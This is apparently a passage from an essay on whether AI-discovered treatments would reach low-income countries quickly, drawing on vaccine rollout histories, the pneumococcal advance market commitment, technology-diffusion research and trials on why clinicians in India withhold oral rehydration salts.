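The things Farmer listed are part of what economists call absorptive capacity, the skills, institutions and infrastructure that a country must already have to make good use of a new technology. The research organization Rethink Priorities uses the idea in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) to ask what AI could do for low- and middle-income countries. It is most hopeful about agriculture and health, where AI could help find drugs and vaccines for neglected diseases. But it expects many countries to lack the capacity to use them fully, and doubts that AI will fully replace trained workers and working supply chains. It recommends that funders pay for AI tools and delivery systems together.

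This report gives less reason for pessimism about health than it may seem to. Rethink Priorities worries mainly that AI may not remove the obstacles to long-run economic growth, such as bad government and the loss of factory jobs to automation. But a country can become much healthier without becoming much richer, and Rethink Priorities accepts that some health tools may work without strong institutions. The report also does not focus on superintelligence, so it is a better guide to AI somewhat beyond today's than to the millions of expert-level AI workers that Amodei imagines.

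*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) claims more generally that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in AI's abilities will. It accepts that those abilities will keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compared AI with electricity and the internet, which it counts as "normal" technologies even though they transformed society.

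Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the reply is correct but that people stop there. They would go on to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by replacing some tests on people with computer simulations or by redesigning regulators. The same reasoning applies to a clinic that keeps running out of drugs, since someone may be able to fix its supply.

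They link to Amodei's essay as an example of a view that often ignores such bottlenecks. That is a little unfair to Amodei, who takes both trials and delivery into account. Their claim about organizations also fits some technologies better than others. A hospital that adopts AI for diagnosis may have to change how its doctors work, keep records and share responsibility, but one that replaces an old malaria pill with a better one has to change very little.

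### Do new treatments meet the old obstacles?

The malaria pill shows why the third premise is the weakest. Obstacles depend on the treatment as well as the country, and a new treatment can be designed to avoid them. The *GCGH Grants Backgrounder*, a document from the Grand Challenges in Global Health research programme, estimated that 151 million vaccine doses sent to developing countries would spoil in one year because of poor refrigeration. In response, the programme funded research into childhood vaccines that would work after one dose and need neither refrigerators nor needles. This research aimed to fix delivery, so it would be misleading to count it only as discovery. Two decades later, however, most childhood vaccines still need refrigeration and are given by injection.

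A new treatment can do a great deal of good even if it faces all the existing obstacles to delivery. If a disease kills 600,000 people a year and nothing can treat it, a cure that reaches one patient in three saves 200,000 lives a year. *Global health R&D at USAID*, a summary of what American research funding had achieved, credits a children's malaria medicine with saving an estimated 750,000 lives since 2009. Estimates in such summaries tend to be generous, but the medicine did not have to reach every sick child to be worth developing.

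Gains from better delivery are also capped, unlike gains from discovery. If people receive a third of the benefit existing treatments could provide, perfect delivery would triple that benefit, and any further gain would require new treatments.

The obstacles can also change. Treated bednets, which had reached so few children when Jones's team wrote, later spread with large amounts of foreign aid. Researchers at the University of North Carolina compared 19 African countries that received help from the President's Malaria Initiative, an American programme launched in 2005, with 13 that did not. The aid was associated with a 16% lower annual risk of a child dying before the age of five, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *US aid to combat malaria in Africa associated with reduced risk*. The two groups of countries may have differed in other ways, so the aid may not explain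 the whole difference. Still, the result fits the second premise well, since money helped where science was not the problem, but it fits the third less well because a fairly new tool spread once someone paid for it.

The weaker premise that still holds is that new treatments will meet many of the old obstacles unless their design avoids them or someone pays to remove them. This is enough to reject forecasts that treat a discovery as a benefit already received, but not enough to show that the realized benefit will be low.

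### Where the two views divide

Most people on both sides accept that delivery often fails and that AI could discover valuable drugs. They differ on questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. **How quickly have earlier vaccines and drugs reached poor countries?** Benefits can spread within a decade only if most AI-discovered treatments move as fast as the quickest of their predecessors, or faster.
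2. **Do clinicians give a treatment once it is cheap and available?** If many do not, shipping a new drug to a clinic will not be enough.
3. **Where do patients drop out of care?** A shorter or gentler treatment helps people who would have stopped taking the old one, but not people who never saw a clinician.
4. **Will poor countries be able to afford the treatments before the patents end?** Cheap discovery does not guarantee a low price.
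5. **How many new treatments can a health system take on at once?** The answer determines whether ten times as many discoveries could bring anything like ten times the benefit.
6. **What form will the treatments take?** A single injection given once in a lifetime asks far less of a clinic than a daily pill that requires regular blood tests.
7. **Can AI improve delivery too?** The delivery-first argument assumes that delivery will stay slow while discovery speeds up. If AI can also keep clinics stocked and help nurses to make better decisions, that assumption fails.

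## How long earlier vaccines and drugs took to reach poor countries

Amodei forecasts that about half of the benefit could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. Childhood vaccines are the best-documented precedent, because WHO and UNICEF have estimated their coverage for most countries in every year since 1980. But they are a lenient test of his forecast, because they have two advantages that most drugs lack. Nurses give them to healthy children at scheduled visits, so nobody has to make a diagnosis, and donors have paid for much of the supply in poor countries since 2000.

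### Seven vaccines from licence to wide use

The years in the table run from a vaccine's first licence anywhere or, for COVID-19, from its first emergency authorization. For Hib and pneumococcal disease, they run from the first conjugate vaccine, the type that protects infants well. The percentages are shares of children worldwide, or of girls for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The COVID-19 row gives the share of people in low-income countries who had at least one dose. The 2025 figures come from WHO's *Immunization coverage*, and the earlier ones are approximate.

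| Vaccine | First licence | Wide use in low-income countries | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 1963 | 1980s | No estimate | No estimate | Under half | 84% |
| Hepatitis B | 1981 | 2000s | Near zero | Under 5% | About 30% | 84% |
| Hib | 1987 | About 2010 | Under 5% | About 10% | About 25% | 78% |
| Pneumococcal | 2000 | About 2012 | Under 5% | About 10% | About 50% | 71% |
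| Rotavirus | 2004 | About 2014 | Under 10% | About 20% | Just under 60% | 61% |
| HPV | 2006 | Early 2020s | Under 10% | Under 20% | Due in 2026 | 33% |
| COVID-19 | 2020 | 2021–22 | About a third | Due in 2030 | Due in 2040 | About a third |

None of the vaccines from hepatitis B to HPV reached a quarter of the world's children within ten years. There is no estimate of measles vaccine coverage for 1973, but in 1974 fewer than 5% of children in developing countries were getting the basic vaccines.

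Worldwide averages also make access in the poorest countries look better than it was, because rich countries start first. No low-income country had begun to use any of a group of newer vaccines, including hepatitis B, within five years of their approval by regulators. After ten years, an average of 4% of low-income countries had. New malaria tools spread faster, with 7% of countries using them after five years and 37% after ten. These figures count countries that had begun using a product, so the share of people who benefited was smaller still.

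Most of the delay for vaccines has been launch lag. Once a country adds a new vaccine to visits that children already make, coverage can rise quickly. Chad introduced pneumococcal vaccine in 2024, 24 years after it was first licensed, and by 2025 about 49% of infants there had received the full course, according to *Historic Milestone*, a statement by Secure PCV Collaborators, a coalition that campaigns for the vaccine. India reached 97% within seven years of starting. Somalia and South Sudan, which started in the same year as Chad, had reached only 20% and 27% by 2025.

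Coverage can rise only to about the share of children who complete the existing vaccination visits. Health officials track this with DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), which 85% of infants received in 2025. Most poor countries give hepatitis B and Hib vaccines in the same injection, so these now reach nearly as many children.

A dose given outside routine vaccination visits reaches far fewer children. WHO recommends an extra dose of hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth, when many babies are at home. This dose reaches 43% of newborns worldwide and 11% in WHO's African region. Coverage can also stay low long after a vaccine is developed. Yellow fever vaccine dates from the 1930s, but its coverage is 53% in the 40 countries and territories at risk.

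### What made vaccines spread faster

Measles vaccine spread slowly at first because most poor countries had no system for giving it. From 1974, WHO's Expanded Programme on Immunization gave them a common schedule, training and ways to keep vaccines cold. In the 1980s UNICEF, led by James Grant, added a political campaign and donors' money. Worldwide measles vaccination coverage rose from under 20% in 1980 to more than 70% in 1990. This is one of the best precedents for rapid uptake, although the vaccine was already 17 years old in 1980.

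Attention then moved elsewhere, and coverage with basic vaccines barely rose in the 1990s. The old vaccines sold for pennies, but newer ones cost far more, so health ministries in poor countries mostly did without them.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, began in 2000 to get vaccines to poor countries sooner. It is a partnership of governments, United Nations agencies, vaccine makers and foundations that pools the demand of dozens of poorer countries, with UNICEF doing most of the buying. A company might ignore an order from Malawi alone, but the pooled orders cover half of the world's children, which is enough demand to plan a factory around. Countries pay a small part of the cost at first and more as they grow richer. The price of the combined vaccine that includes hepatitis B and Hib fell from more than $3 a dose in Gavi's early years to less than $1.

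Only 13 low-income countries routinely used Hib vaccine in 2004, but 66 had decided to adopt it by the end of 2008, according to *Accelerating Policy Decisions to Adopt Type b Vaccine*. Rethink Priorities' *Vaccine delivery*, which covers several diseases, finds that price seems to have caused much of the delay in some cases, and that Gavi largely removed that obstacle for countries that qualified for its help.

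The countries that did not qualify for Gavi's support provide a rough comparison. Secure PCV Collaborators list 23 low- and middle-income countries that still don't offer pneumococcal vaccine, and most of them are too rich to qualify. They include China, Egypt and Thailand, while Rwanda and Sierra Leone, which are much poorer, have passed 90% coverage. National wealth therefore explains less about coverage than one might expect, at least for a product that donors subsidize.

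Gavi supported the HPV vaccine for years, but the rollout stalled, partly because manufacturers could not make enough. Coverage in Gavi's countries was 3% in 2019. Gavi's *7 things everyone should know about the state of global immunisation* (2025) reports that it reached 25% in 2024, and it rose to 29% in 2025. The increase followed a new push by Gavi in 2023, larger supplies and many countries' decision to give one dose instead of two. By the end of 2025, 93 countries used the single dose, which lets the same supply vaccinate twice as many people.

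### The advance market commitment

Companies had little reason to build factories to make pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries that might never order it. In 2007, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply a suitable vaccine. This was the first advance market commitment, a promise, made before companies can supply a product at scale, to subsidize purchases of it.

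Each company that joined agreed to sell a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received an extra $3.50 per dose on early sales until it had used up its share of the $1.5 billion. That share depended on how much of the scheme's target of 200 million doses a year the company promised to supply.

GSK and Pfizer joined in 2010, and each initially promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the target, so each qualified for 15% of the money, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that would subsidize about 64 million of the 300 million doses each company had promised over the decade. If a company charged the maximum price throughout, it would earn an average of $4.25 a dose, including the subsidy.

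Michael Kremer, an economist who helped devise the idea, and other supporters of the scheme point out that rotavirus vaccine reached poor countries at about the same time, without a similar commitment, and spread more slowly there during the 2010s. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that donors were overpaying two rich companies for vaccines the companies had nearly finished developing. An early version had been on sale in the United States since 2000.

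The scheme did little for the discovery of these vaccines, as critics say, but its more immediate purpose was to get factories built and hold down the long-term price. It is harder to judge how much sooner the doses came because of it, because Gavi was already buying vaccines in bulk and would probably have bought this one at some price.

The comparison with rotavirus vaccine cannot settle that question, because rotavirus vaccine also had shortages and the result depends on when one starts counting. Twenty years after first licence, rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment, was reaching just under 60% of the world's children, and pneumococcal vaccine about 50%. But the commitment operated for only the second of pneumococcal vaccine's two decades. It probably brought supply forward by some years, though nobody can say with confidence how many.

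Competition has since lowered the price further. The Serum Institute of India now sells a pneumococcal vaccine to Gavi's countries for $1.55 a dose, less than half the original maximum price. Attracting new makers was one of the scheme's aims, but the Serum Institute did not join until 2020.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 vaccines are the nearest precedent for the speed Amodei has in mind. Britain authorized the first fully tested one in December 2020. In February 2021, Ghana received the first shipment from COVAX, a programme led by Gavi, WHO and the epidemic-vaccine funder CEPI. This lag of under three months was unprecedented for a poor country.

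By the end of 2021, about three quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Coverage in low-income countries rose to about a quarter by the end of 2022 and levelled off at about a third. These countries followed the pattern of Country C, the imaginary country described earlier that starts early but then stalls.

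Poor countries were short of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 mainly because rich countries had reserved most of the early doses and India, on which COVAX relied, stopped exporting them when its own cases surged. The capacity of clinics had little to do with the shortage. COVAX had hoped to supply 2 billion doses that year and supplied about half that number. Many of the doses that rich countries donated arrived close to their expiry dates.

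By 2022 Covid-19 vaccine doses were plentiful, but coverage in poor countries still levelled off. These countries had good systems for vaccinating infants but few for vaccinating adults. Many people had already caught the virus, and in young populations most had little fear of dying from it. Coverage of one third is therefore less of a failure than it would be for measles. But many doses arrived after the worst waves, when they could prevent fewer deaths. Coverage figures do not show that a pandemic vaccine loses much of its value when it comes a year late.

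### Why basic coverage stalled

The latest WHO and UNICEF estimates, published in July 2026, put DTP3 coverage at 85% of the world's infants. This is one percentage point below the 2019 level, and coverage has stayed within the same narrow range since 2009, according to UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). An estimated 13.5 million infants received no vaccine in their first year. Officials identify these "zero-dose" children by whether they missed the first DTP dose.

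*The state of global immunisation in eight charts* (Geddes, 2026) reports that DTP3 coverage averaged 83% in 2025 across the 57 countries that Gavi supports. Most of these are lower-middle-income countries. The 26 low-income countries have done worse, with coverage falling from 75% in 2019 to 70% in 2024, according to Gavi.

War explains much of this. More than half of zero-dose children live in countries that UNICEF classes as fragile, conflict-affected or vulnerable, though these countries have only about a third of the world's children. Coverage there can rise or fall quickly. In Sudan, the share of infants getting a first DTP dose rose by 35 percentage points in 2025, even though the war continued, because health workers could reach more places. Syria's share fell by 6 points.

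If births rise by 2% a year, a country has to vaccinate about 22% more infants after ten years just to keep the same coverage. That takes more staff, more clinics and more money without raising coverage. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reports that its countries vaccinated a record 73 million children in 2025, while 9.5 million infants still received no vaccines.

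Many families also start the vaccination schedule but do not finish it. UNICEF estimates that 7.3 million infants received a first DTP dose but dropped out before their first measles dose. These children could reach a vaccinator at least some of the time, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

Coverage has stalled in richer countries too. Of the countries with coverage below 90% in 2019, UNICEF counts 30 that have improved and 65 that are stagnating or getting worse. South Africa's coverage with the first DTP dose has fallen by 20 percentage points since 2019. UNICEF attributes such declines in richer countries to weaker political commitment, problems in health services and growing distrust of vaccines.

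The figures may soon get worse. UNICEF says they do not yet show the full effect of recent aid cuts, and Gavi has not raised all the money it needs for 2026–30. The figures may also become less reliable, because countries submitted only 18 national vaccination surveys for the latest estimates, down from 50 in 2024.

The share of children reached has stalled, but those who are reached are protected against more diseases. Gavi measures this as "breadth of protection", the average coverage of the vaccines it supports. In the countries Gavi supports, this average rose by 16 percentage points between 2019 and 2025 to 65%, matching the rest of the world for the first time. An AI-discovered vaccine could reach most children through the same system soon after its launch, but it would do little for the children who now get no vaccines, who are often the most likely to die.

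### Two centuries of other technologies

Other inventions also reach poor countries late. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones, in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention.

Records of when a technology first arrived are often missing, so the economists inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, an update for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give a simple version of the equation for a single country and technology:

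$$y_t = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - \beta_4)$$

Here $y_t$ is the logarithm of how much the country uses the technology in year $t$, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $\beta_4$ is the adoption lag in years. The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology probably arrived recently. The term $\beta_1$ moves the whole curve up or down, so it helps show how heavily the country uses the technology after it arrives. The full model also adjusts for income.

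An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), illustrates this with steam and motor ships. It estimates that the United States adopted them in 1813, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The draft also shows that lags have been shrinking for two centuries. If one technology was invented ten years after another, its adoption lag was about 4.3 years shorter. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. This suggests that the lag for a new treatment could depend more on the treatment than on the country, although the differences between technologies partly reflect differences between the 19th and 20th centuries.

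A technology's benefits depend on how intensively people use it as well as when it arrives, so shorter lags only partly support Amodei's optimism. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) measures the two separately for 25 technologies. The average lag was 42 years, and lags fell faster in non-Western countries than in Western ones. But intensity of use in non-Western countries averaged only 47% of the Western level, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. For each year later that a technology was invented, non-Western countries' relative use of it was about 0.5% lower, which adds up to about 40% over a century.

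Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found that average adoption lags had fallen from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. They also found that the gap in intensity of use had closed for mobile networks, and that developing countries were ahead of advanced ones with 4G.

This exception is weaker than it looks, because the figures for mobile networks include everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they have a phone. By the same method, mobile phone use was 43% of the advanced-country level, and internet use was 44%.

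These studies provide little direct evidence about medicines. Comin and Hobijn's only medical technology was the MRI scanner. Comin and Mestieri covered kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery, but had usable estimates for only 16 to 24 countries each. None of the studies includes a vaccine or a pill, which poor countries can import without building infrastructure such as railways or training surgeons. The method also works poorly with patchy data, and Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise. Their work supports a general warning that a technology can be present in every country while most people in poor countries still lack it, but it does not provide a number to apply to AI-discovered drugs.

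### Choosing fair comparisons

Either side could easily support its case by choosing examples. Delivery looks hopeless judging by the yellow fever vaccine, but easy judging by the vaccine against meningitis A, which has all but eliminated the disease from a belt of Africa.

One safeguard is to choose the cases before looking at how they turned out, for example by taking every vaccine that WHO has recommended for all children since 1974. Even this list would make the record look too good, because it would leave out products that WHO never recommended or that no company offered to poor countries. The seven vaccines in the table have the same flaw, since all of them were important enough for WHO and donors to promote. Research on the know-do gap tends to make the record look too bad, because people study treatments that are failing to reach patients.

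The cases should also resemble the treatments that AI is likely to produce. Many of those will be drugs that a doctor must prescribe after a diagnosis, and patients may have to take them for years. Infant vaccines are too optimistic a guide to how quickly such drugs will spread. Drugs for HIV and hepatitis C are a closer match, although their spread depended heavily on patents and prices. The MRI scanner may be a better comparison for a treatment that needs a specialist and a scanner, such as rentosertib.

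Recent cases deserve more weight, because Gavi, cheaper manufacturing and mobile phones did not exist when the measles vaccine appeared. Worldwide coverage in year ten was under 5% for hepatitis B vaccine, about 10% for Hib and pneumococcal vaccines, and no more than about 20% for rotavirus and HPV vaccines. That improvement took a quarter of a century, and coverage in year ten was still far below 50%.

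### Which cases meet the forecast

The strictest fair test is whether a product reached half of the people who needed it in low-income countries within ten years of its first licence. None of the vaccines for measles, hepatitis B, Hib, pneumococcal disease, rotavirus or HPV did. COVID-19 vaccines have until 2030, but their coverage has stayed at about a third, and few people in those countries still want them.

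The meningitis A vaccine, MenAfriVac, passes. The Serum Institute made it for the African countries that needed it, at less than 50 cents a dose, and the funders planned the vaccination campaigns while scientists were still developing it. Three countries began using it in 2010, within about a year of its first licence. WHO reports that campaigns have since reached more than 400 million people and that nobody has confirmed a case of meningitis A in the region since 2017. The vaccine would fail if judged by routine coverage of infants, which is only about 30% across the 26 countries, but the campaigns achieved their aim of stopping the disease.

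More cases meet the forecast's requirement if we count from when donors begin to pay for a large rollout. Measles vaccine roughly met it between 1980 and 1990. Pneumococcal vaccine reached about half of the children in Gavi's countries in the decade after the advance market commitment began. HPV vaccine coverage in those countries rose 4 percentage points in 2025, and at that pace would pass 50% in about 2031, eight years after Gavi's new push began. Malaria vaccines, now in 25 African countries, are Gavi's fastest routine rollout yet.

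This history supports Amodei's condition of "a huge effort". With enough money and a system to build on, a programme can deliver half of the benefit within ten years, and several have done so or come close. But the effort usually started a decade or more after the first licence, so a forecast that starts with the arrival of powerful AI has to include that wait.

For vaccines against six diseases, the median time from first licence to first use in any Gavi-supported country was 5.4 years. As a rough calculation, suppose again that approvals arrive at an even rate over ten years, but that each vaccine launches in a low-income country 5.4 years after approval and then takes three years to reach 70% coverage, the recent level of DTP3 in low-income countries. Average coverage across all of the vaccines at the end of the decade would be about 22%. This figure is too high for most countries, since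 they start later than the first. To reach 50%, with everything else the same, the launch lag would have to fall to about 16 months. COVID-19 vaccines and MenAfriVac both had shorter lags than that in the first countries to receive them, and in both cases people had started to arrange the supply before the vaccine was licensed.

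## Why a known, cheap treatment is not given: oral rehydration salts

Most drugs, unlike routine vaccines, reach a patient only if a clinician decides to give them, and clinicians often decide against oral rehydration salts. The salts are unpatented, need no refrigeration and have been on sale for decades, so they are a good test of whether price and ignorance explain why a treatment goes unused.

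### A drink that costs a few cents

Diarrhoea can kill by draining the body of water and salt. Plain water is a poor replacement because a sick child's gut absorbs too little of it. But the gut wall absorbs sodium and glucose together, and water follows them. This still works during most kinds of diarrhoea, so a drink with the right amounts of sugar and salt can replace the lost fluid. The drink doesn't stop the diarrhoea, which usually ends on its own within days.

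Doctors first treated patients with oral rehydration salts in 1968, as Cash recounts in *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community* (2021). Ten years later *The Lancet* called the treatment "potentially the most important medical advance of this century". Charity Entrepreneurship's *Scaling up ORS and zinc co packs* (2024) cites a review of 17 trials that found no important difference in results between oral rehydration and an intravenous drip. It also cites an estimate that the salts might prevent 93% of diarrhoea deaths if every child with diarrhoea got them. In India a course of two packets costs about $0.15, according to Global Health NOW's *Child Diarrhea Has a Cheap and Easy Fix* (2024).

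Diarrhoea still killed about 444,000 children under five in 2021, 63% fewer than in 2000 (UNICEF's *Diarrhoea remains a leading killer of young children*). Nearly half of cases worldwide are not treated with oral rehydration salts. Coverage varies from 85% in Sierra Leone in 2019 to 35% in Bauchi, a state in northern Nigeria. These figures are old because the surveys are infrequent. Our World in Data (2026) updated its series in July 2026, but the data end in 2021.

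The coverage figures don't account for how ill each child was. Coverage of 50% could still prevent most deaths if the sickest half got the salts, but the salts may not go mainly to the sickest children. *The Influence of Episode Severity on Caregiver Recall, Care-seeking, and Treatment* found that in three Indian states, a child's chance of getting salts and zinc depended less on how severe the illness seemed than on the state and on whether the family went to a public or private provider.

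### What clinicians in Bihar knew and did

*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care for Childhood Diarrhea* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) studied 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, one of India's poorest states. Four in five had no formal medical qualification, as is normal in the area. The researchers gave each practitioner a vignette about a two-year-old with diarrhoea. They then sent 178 of them standardized patients, actors who posed as the child's father and described the same case.

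| Treatment for the two-year-old | Said they would give it | Gave it to the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Salts, with no unnecessary drugs | 3.5% | 0% |
| Salts plus antibiotics or other unnecessary drugs | 68.8% | 17.4% |
| Potentially harmful drugs and no salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Other medicines and no salts | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 0.6% | 7.3% |

About 72% of practitioners said they would give the salts, but only 17% did. Their answers also showed a lack of knowledge. About 65% said they would give antibiotics with the salts, so most of them knew that the salts help but did not know, or did not accept, that antibiotics usually do not.

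The actors left the child at home and described no signs of dehydration, so omitting oral rehydration salts was less dangerous than it would be for a very ill child. But the practitioners had too little information to know that. The average visit lasted 1.6 minutes. 13% of practitioners asked whether the child was taking fluids, and 2% asked about urination.

### Three explanations tested at once

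To find out why providers don't give the salts, Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues ran a randomized trial with more than 2,000 private clinics and pharmacies (*What Drives Poor Quality of Care for Child Diarrhea?*, 2024). The trial covered 253 towns in Bihar and in Karnataka, a richer state where more children get the salts. Before the trial, 86% of the clinicians and pharmacists said they would give salts to a child with diarrhoea (NIH, *Identifying barriers to life-saving diarrhea care*, 2024).

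The researchers tested three common explanations. Clinicians might think that parents do not want the salts, which taste bad and bring no visible relief. They might prefer to sell antibiotics, which earn them nearly twice the profit. Or they might have run out of salts and sell whatever else they have in stock.

To test whether patients' preferences affect treatment, the researchers randomly assigned actors to show the clinician a photo of a packet of oral rehydration salts, show a photo of antibiotics, or ask for advice. Some of the actors who asked for advice also said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the clinician could not profit from recommending an expensive one. To test the effect of shortages, they gave every provider in half of the towns a six-week supply of salts.

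| Explanation | What the researchers changed | Effect on the share giving salts | Share of the shortfall it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians think parents don't want salts | The actor showed a photo of the salts | Up 27 points, from 28% to 55% | 42% |
| Salts are out of stock | Providers received six weeks' supply | Up 7 points, and 17 points in clinics that sell medicines | 6% |
| Other medicines earn more | The actor said he would buy elsewhere | No effect on average, but up 9 points in pharmacies | 5% |

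The last column combines the effect of removing each barrier with how common the barrier is. *A common medication could save half a million children with diarrhea* (Raffio, 2024) reports that an estimated 42% of patients ordinarily got the salts and 16% showed they wanted them. If all patients showed they wanted the salts, the share getting them would rise by 24.5 points, to 66.5%, closing 42% of the 58-point gap between current practice and giving salts to everyone.

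Only 42% of providers had salts in stock, but shortages explained little of why the salts were not given. A clinician who has none can still tell a father to buy them at the shop next door, and clinicians may prescribe antibiotics instead even when they have salts.

The three explanations together account for 53% of the shortfall. Nobody has yet explained the other 47%. Even when an actor held up a photo of the salts, 45% of providers did not give or prescribe them.

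### What parents want and what they say

Wagner and colleagues call the main barrier a misperception. Providers thought that 18% of their patients wanted salts, whereas parents surveyed at home named salts most often as their favourite treatment. But only 16% of patients expressed a preference for salts at the clinic, close to the providers' estimate. Providers seem to have judged fairly well what parents ask for but misjudged what parents would like when they don't ask.

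The results for actors who asked for antibiotics support this reading. According to Global Health NOW, actors who asked for salts were twice as likely to get them as those who asked for antibiotics or those who asked for nothing. Clinicians apparently treated a father who stated no preference much like one who wanted antibiotics.

But the trial changed what patients asked for and did not directly change what clinicians believed. A father who shows a photo of the salts may get them because he seems well informed, or because agreeing is quicker than arguing. Correcting clinicians' beliefs might therefore achieve less than the 42% suggests.

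Clinicians' beliefs about what parents want also have some basis. In *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013) asked caregivers in India and Kenya to rank treatments by strength. In India, 62% ranked antibiotics first and 23% ranked the salts first, and the Kenyan results were similar. A parent can prefer the salts and still think antibiotics are stronger, so a clinician who hears a parent call antibiotics stronger could easily misjudge which treatment the parent prefers.

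The same team then studied the opposite error, giving antibiotics to children who do not need them. *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of providers prescribed antibiotics without any sign of a bacterial infection. Of the providers who knew that antibiotics were inappropriate, 62% prescribed them anyway. Teaching the rest that antibiotics were inappropriate would therefore cut prescribing by only about 6 percentage points, while getting providers to act on what they already knew would cut it by 30. USC's *Provider misperceptions, not knowledge or profit, drive inappropriate antibiotic prescribing in India* reports that antibiotic use fell by 17 points when actors asked for salts. In a choice experiment, 1,189 caregivers did not favour providers who gave antibiotics over those who gave salts.

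This is strong evidence against ignorance as the main cause, at least among private providers in two Indian states. The evidence against profit is weaker. The trial removed the profit from one sale, but not the effects of decades in which drug companies had a reason to promote antibiotics and little reason to promote a packet worth a few cents. After a training programme in three Indian states, public health workers, who do not live by selling medicines, gave salts in 74–84% of observed visits, compared with 57% for private rural practitioners (Lamberti, Fischer Walker and colleagues, *The Association between Provider Practice and Knowledge of ORS and Zinc Supplementation*, 2015). Public and private workers also differ in other ways, so profit may not explain the difference.

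### Teaching every mother in Bangladesh

Bangladesh bypassed its clinicians to spread oral rehydration treatment. In 1980 it had fewer than one doctor for every 10,000 people in rural areas, and the government was distributing packets of the salts through health facilities that most villagers rarely used. The packets came with written instructions to mix the salts with a litre of water, but fewer than 5% of rural women could read and nobody there had a standard litre container. Many doctors resisted the treatment because giving fluids to a child with diarrhoea seemed wrong to them and they earned almost nothing from the salts.

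BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity now the largest in the world, decided to teach every mother in the country to make the drink at home. The recipe was a three-finger pinch of salt and a fistful of raw sugar in half a litre of water. WHO had serious reservations about homemade solutions, but BRAC tested this one on patients in Dhaka and found it worked about as well as the standard formula for mild and moderate cases.

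Cash, who helped run the first trials of oral rehydration, describes the campaign. Young women from the district went from house to house and spent about 20 minutes with each mother. They carried a half-litre cup and scratched a mark on one of the family's pots to show how much water to use. BRAC cut its lesson from 17 points to 7. Later a monitor visited a random tenth of the mothers, questioned them and asked them to make the drink. BRAC paid the teachers according to the results, from four taka for each mother who knew six or seven of the points and could make the drink to nothing for a mother who could not make it.

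In ten years the teachers reached 12 million households. Cash reports that over 90% of mothers learned to make the drink, and that about 70% still reported knowing and using it 15 years later. Families in Bangladesh used some form of oral rehydration in about half of all episodes of diarrhoea and in 82% of the more severe ones.

Packets later replaced the homemade drink, partly because of worries about mixing mistakes. A non-profit company sold them under the brand name ORSaline, advertised them nationally and got them into village shops. Billah, Raihana and colleagues (2019) report in *Bangladesh* that the share of the country's children with diarrhoea who received packets rose from 50% in 1993 to 77% in 2014, which they call the highest national figure in the world. Using a computer model, they estimate that the salts and better child nutrition together saved about 70,000 lives in 2015.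 Bangladesh also became richer and many more women learned to read, so BRAC was not responsible for all of the improvement.

The campaign also seems to have changed what sellers do. In Bangladesh, 77% of children taken to shops and unqualified practitioners got the salts, compared with only 36% of children taken to medically qualified providers in India (*Understanding where parents take their sick children and why it matters*). This would make sense if sellers give parents what they think parents want, since Bangladeshi parents had learned to want the salts.

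Coverage grew slowly, however, reaching 50% about 25 years after the first patients drank the solution and 13 years after BRAC began. Zinc tablets, which shorten long bouts of diarrhoea, spread faster. They went on sale across Bangladesh in 2006, and by 2014 about 49% of children with diarrhoea were getting them. That is close to the pace Dario Amodei's forecast requires, but zinc had the advantage of being added to a treatment that families already knew.

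### Free delivery to the home

Families may also find the salts too expensive, which the Indian trial did not test. *The role of price and convenience in use of oral rehydration salts* (Wagner, Asiimwe and colleagues, 2019) tested this in 118 Ugandan villages, where a packet costs $0.15. BRAC had trained a health worker in each village to sell salts and other goods. The researchers randomly assigned these workers to four groups, and four weeks later asked families how they had treated any recent diarrhoea.

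| What the health worker did | Share of cases treated with salts |
|---|---|
| Sold salts as usual | 56% |
| Offered to sell salts at the family's home | 64% |
| Gave vouchers for free salts at the worker's own home | 74% |
| Delivered free salts to the family's home | 77% |

Free delivery raised use by 19 percentage points compared with the usual arrangement and by 12 points compared with home sales, after adjusting for differences between the groups. It also doubled the share of children who got salts on the first day of illness. Home delivery made little difference compared with a free voucher, probably because most families lived within a few minutes' walk of the health worker.

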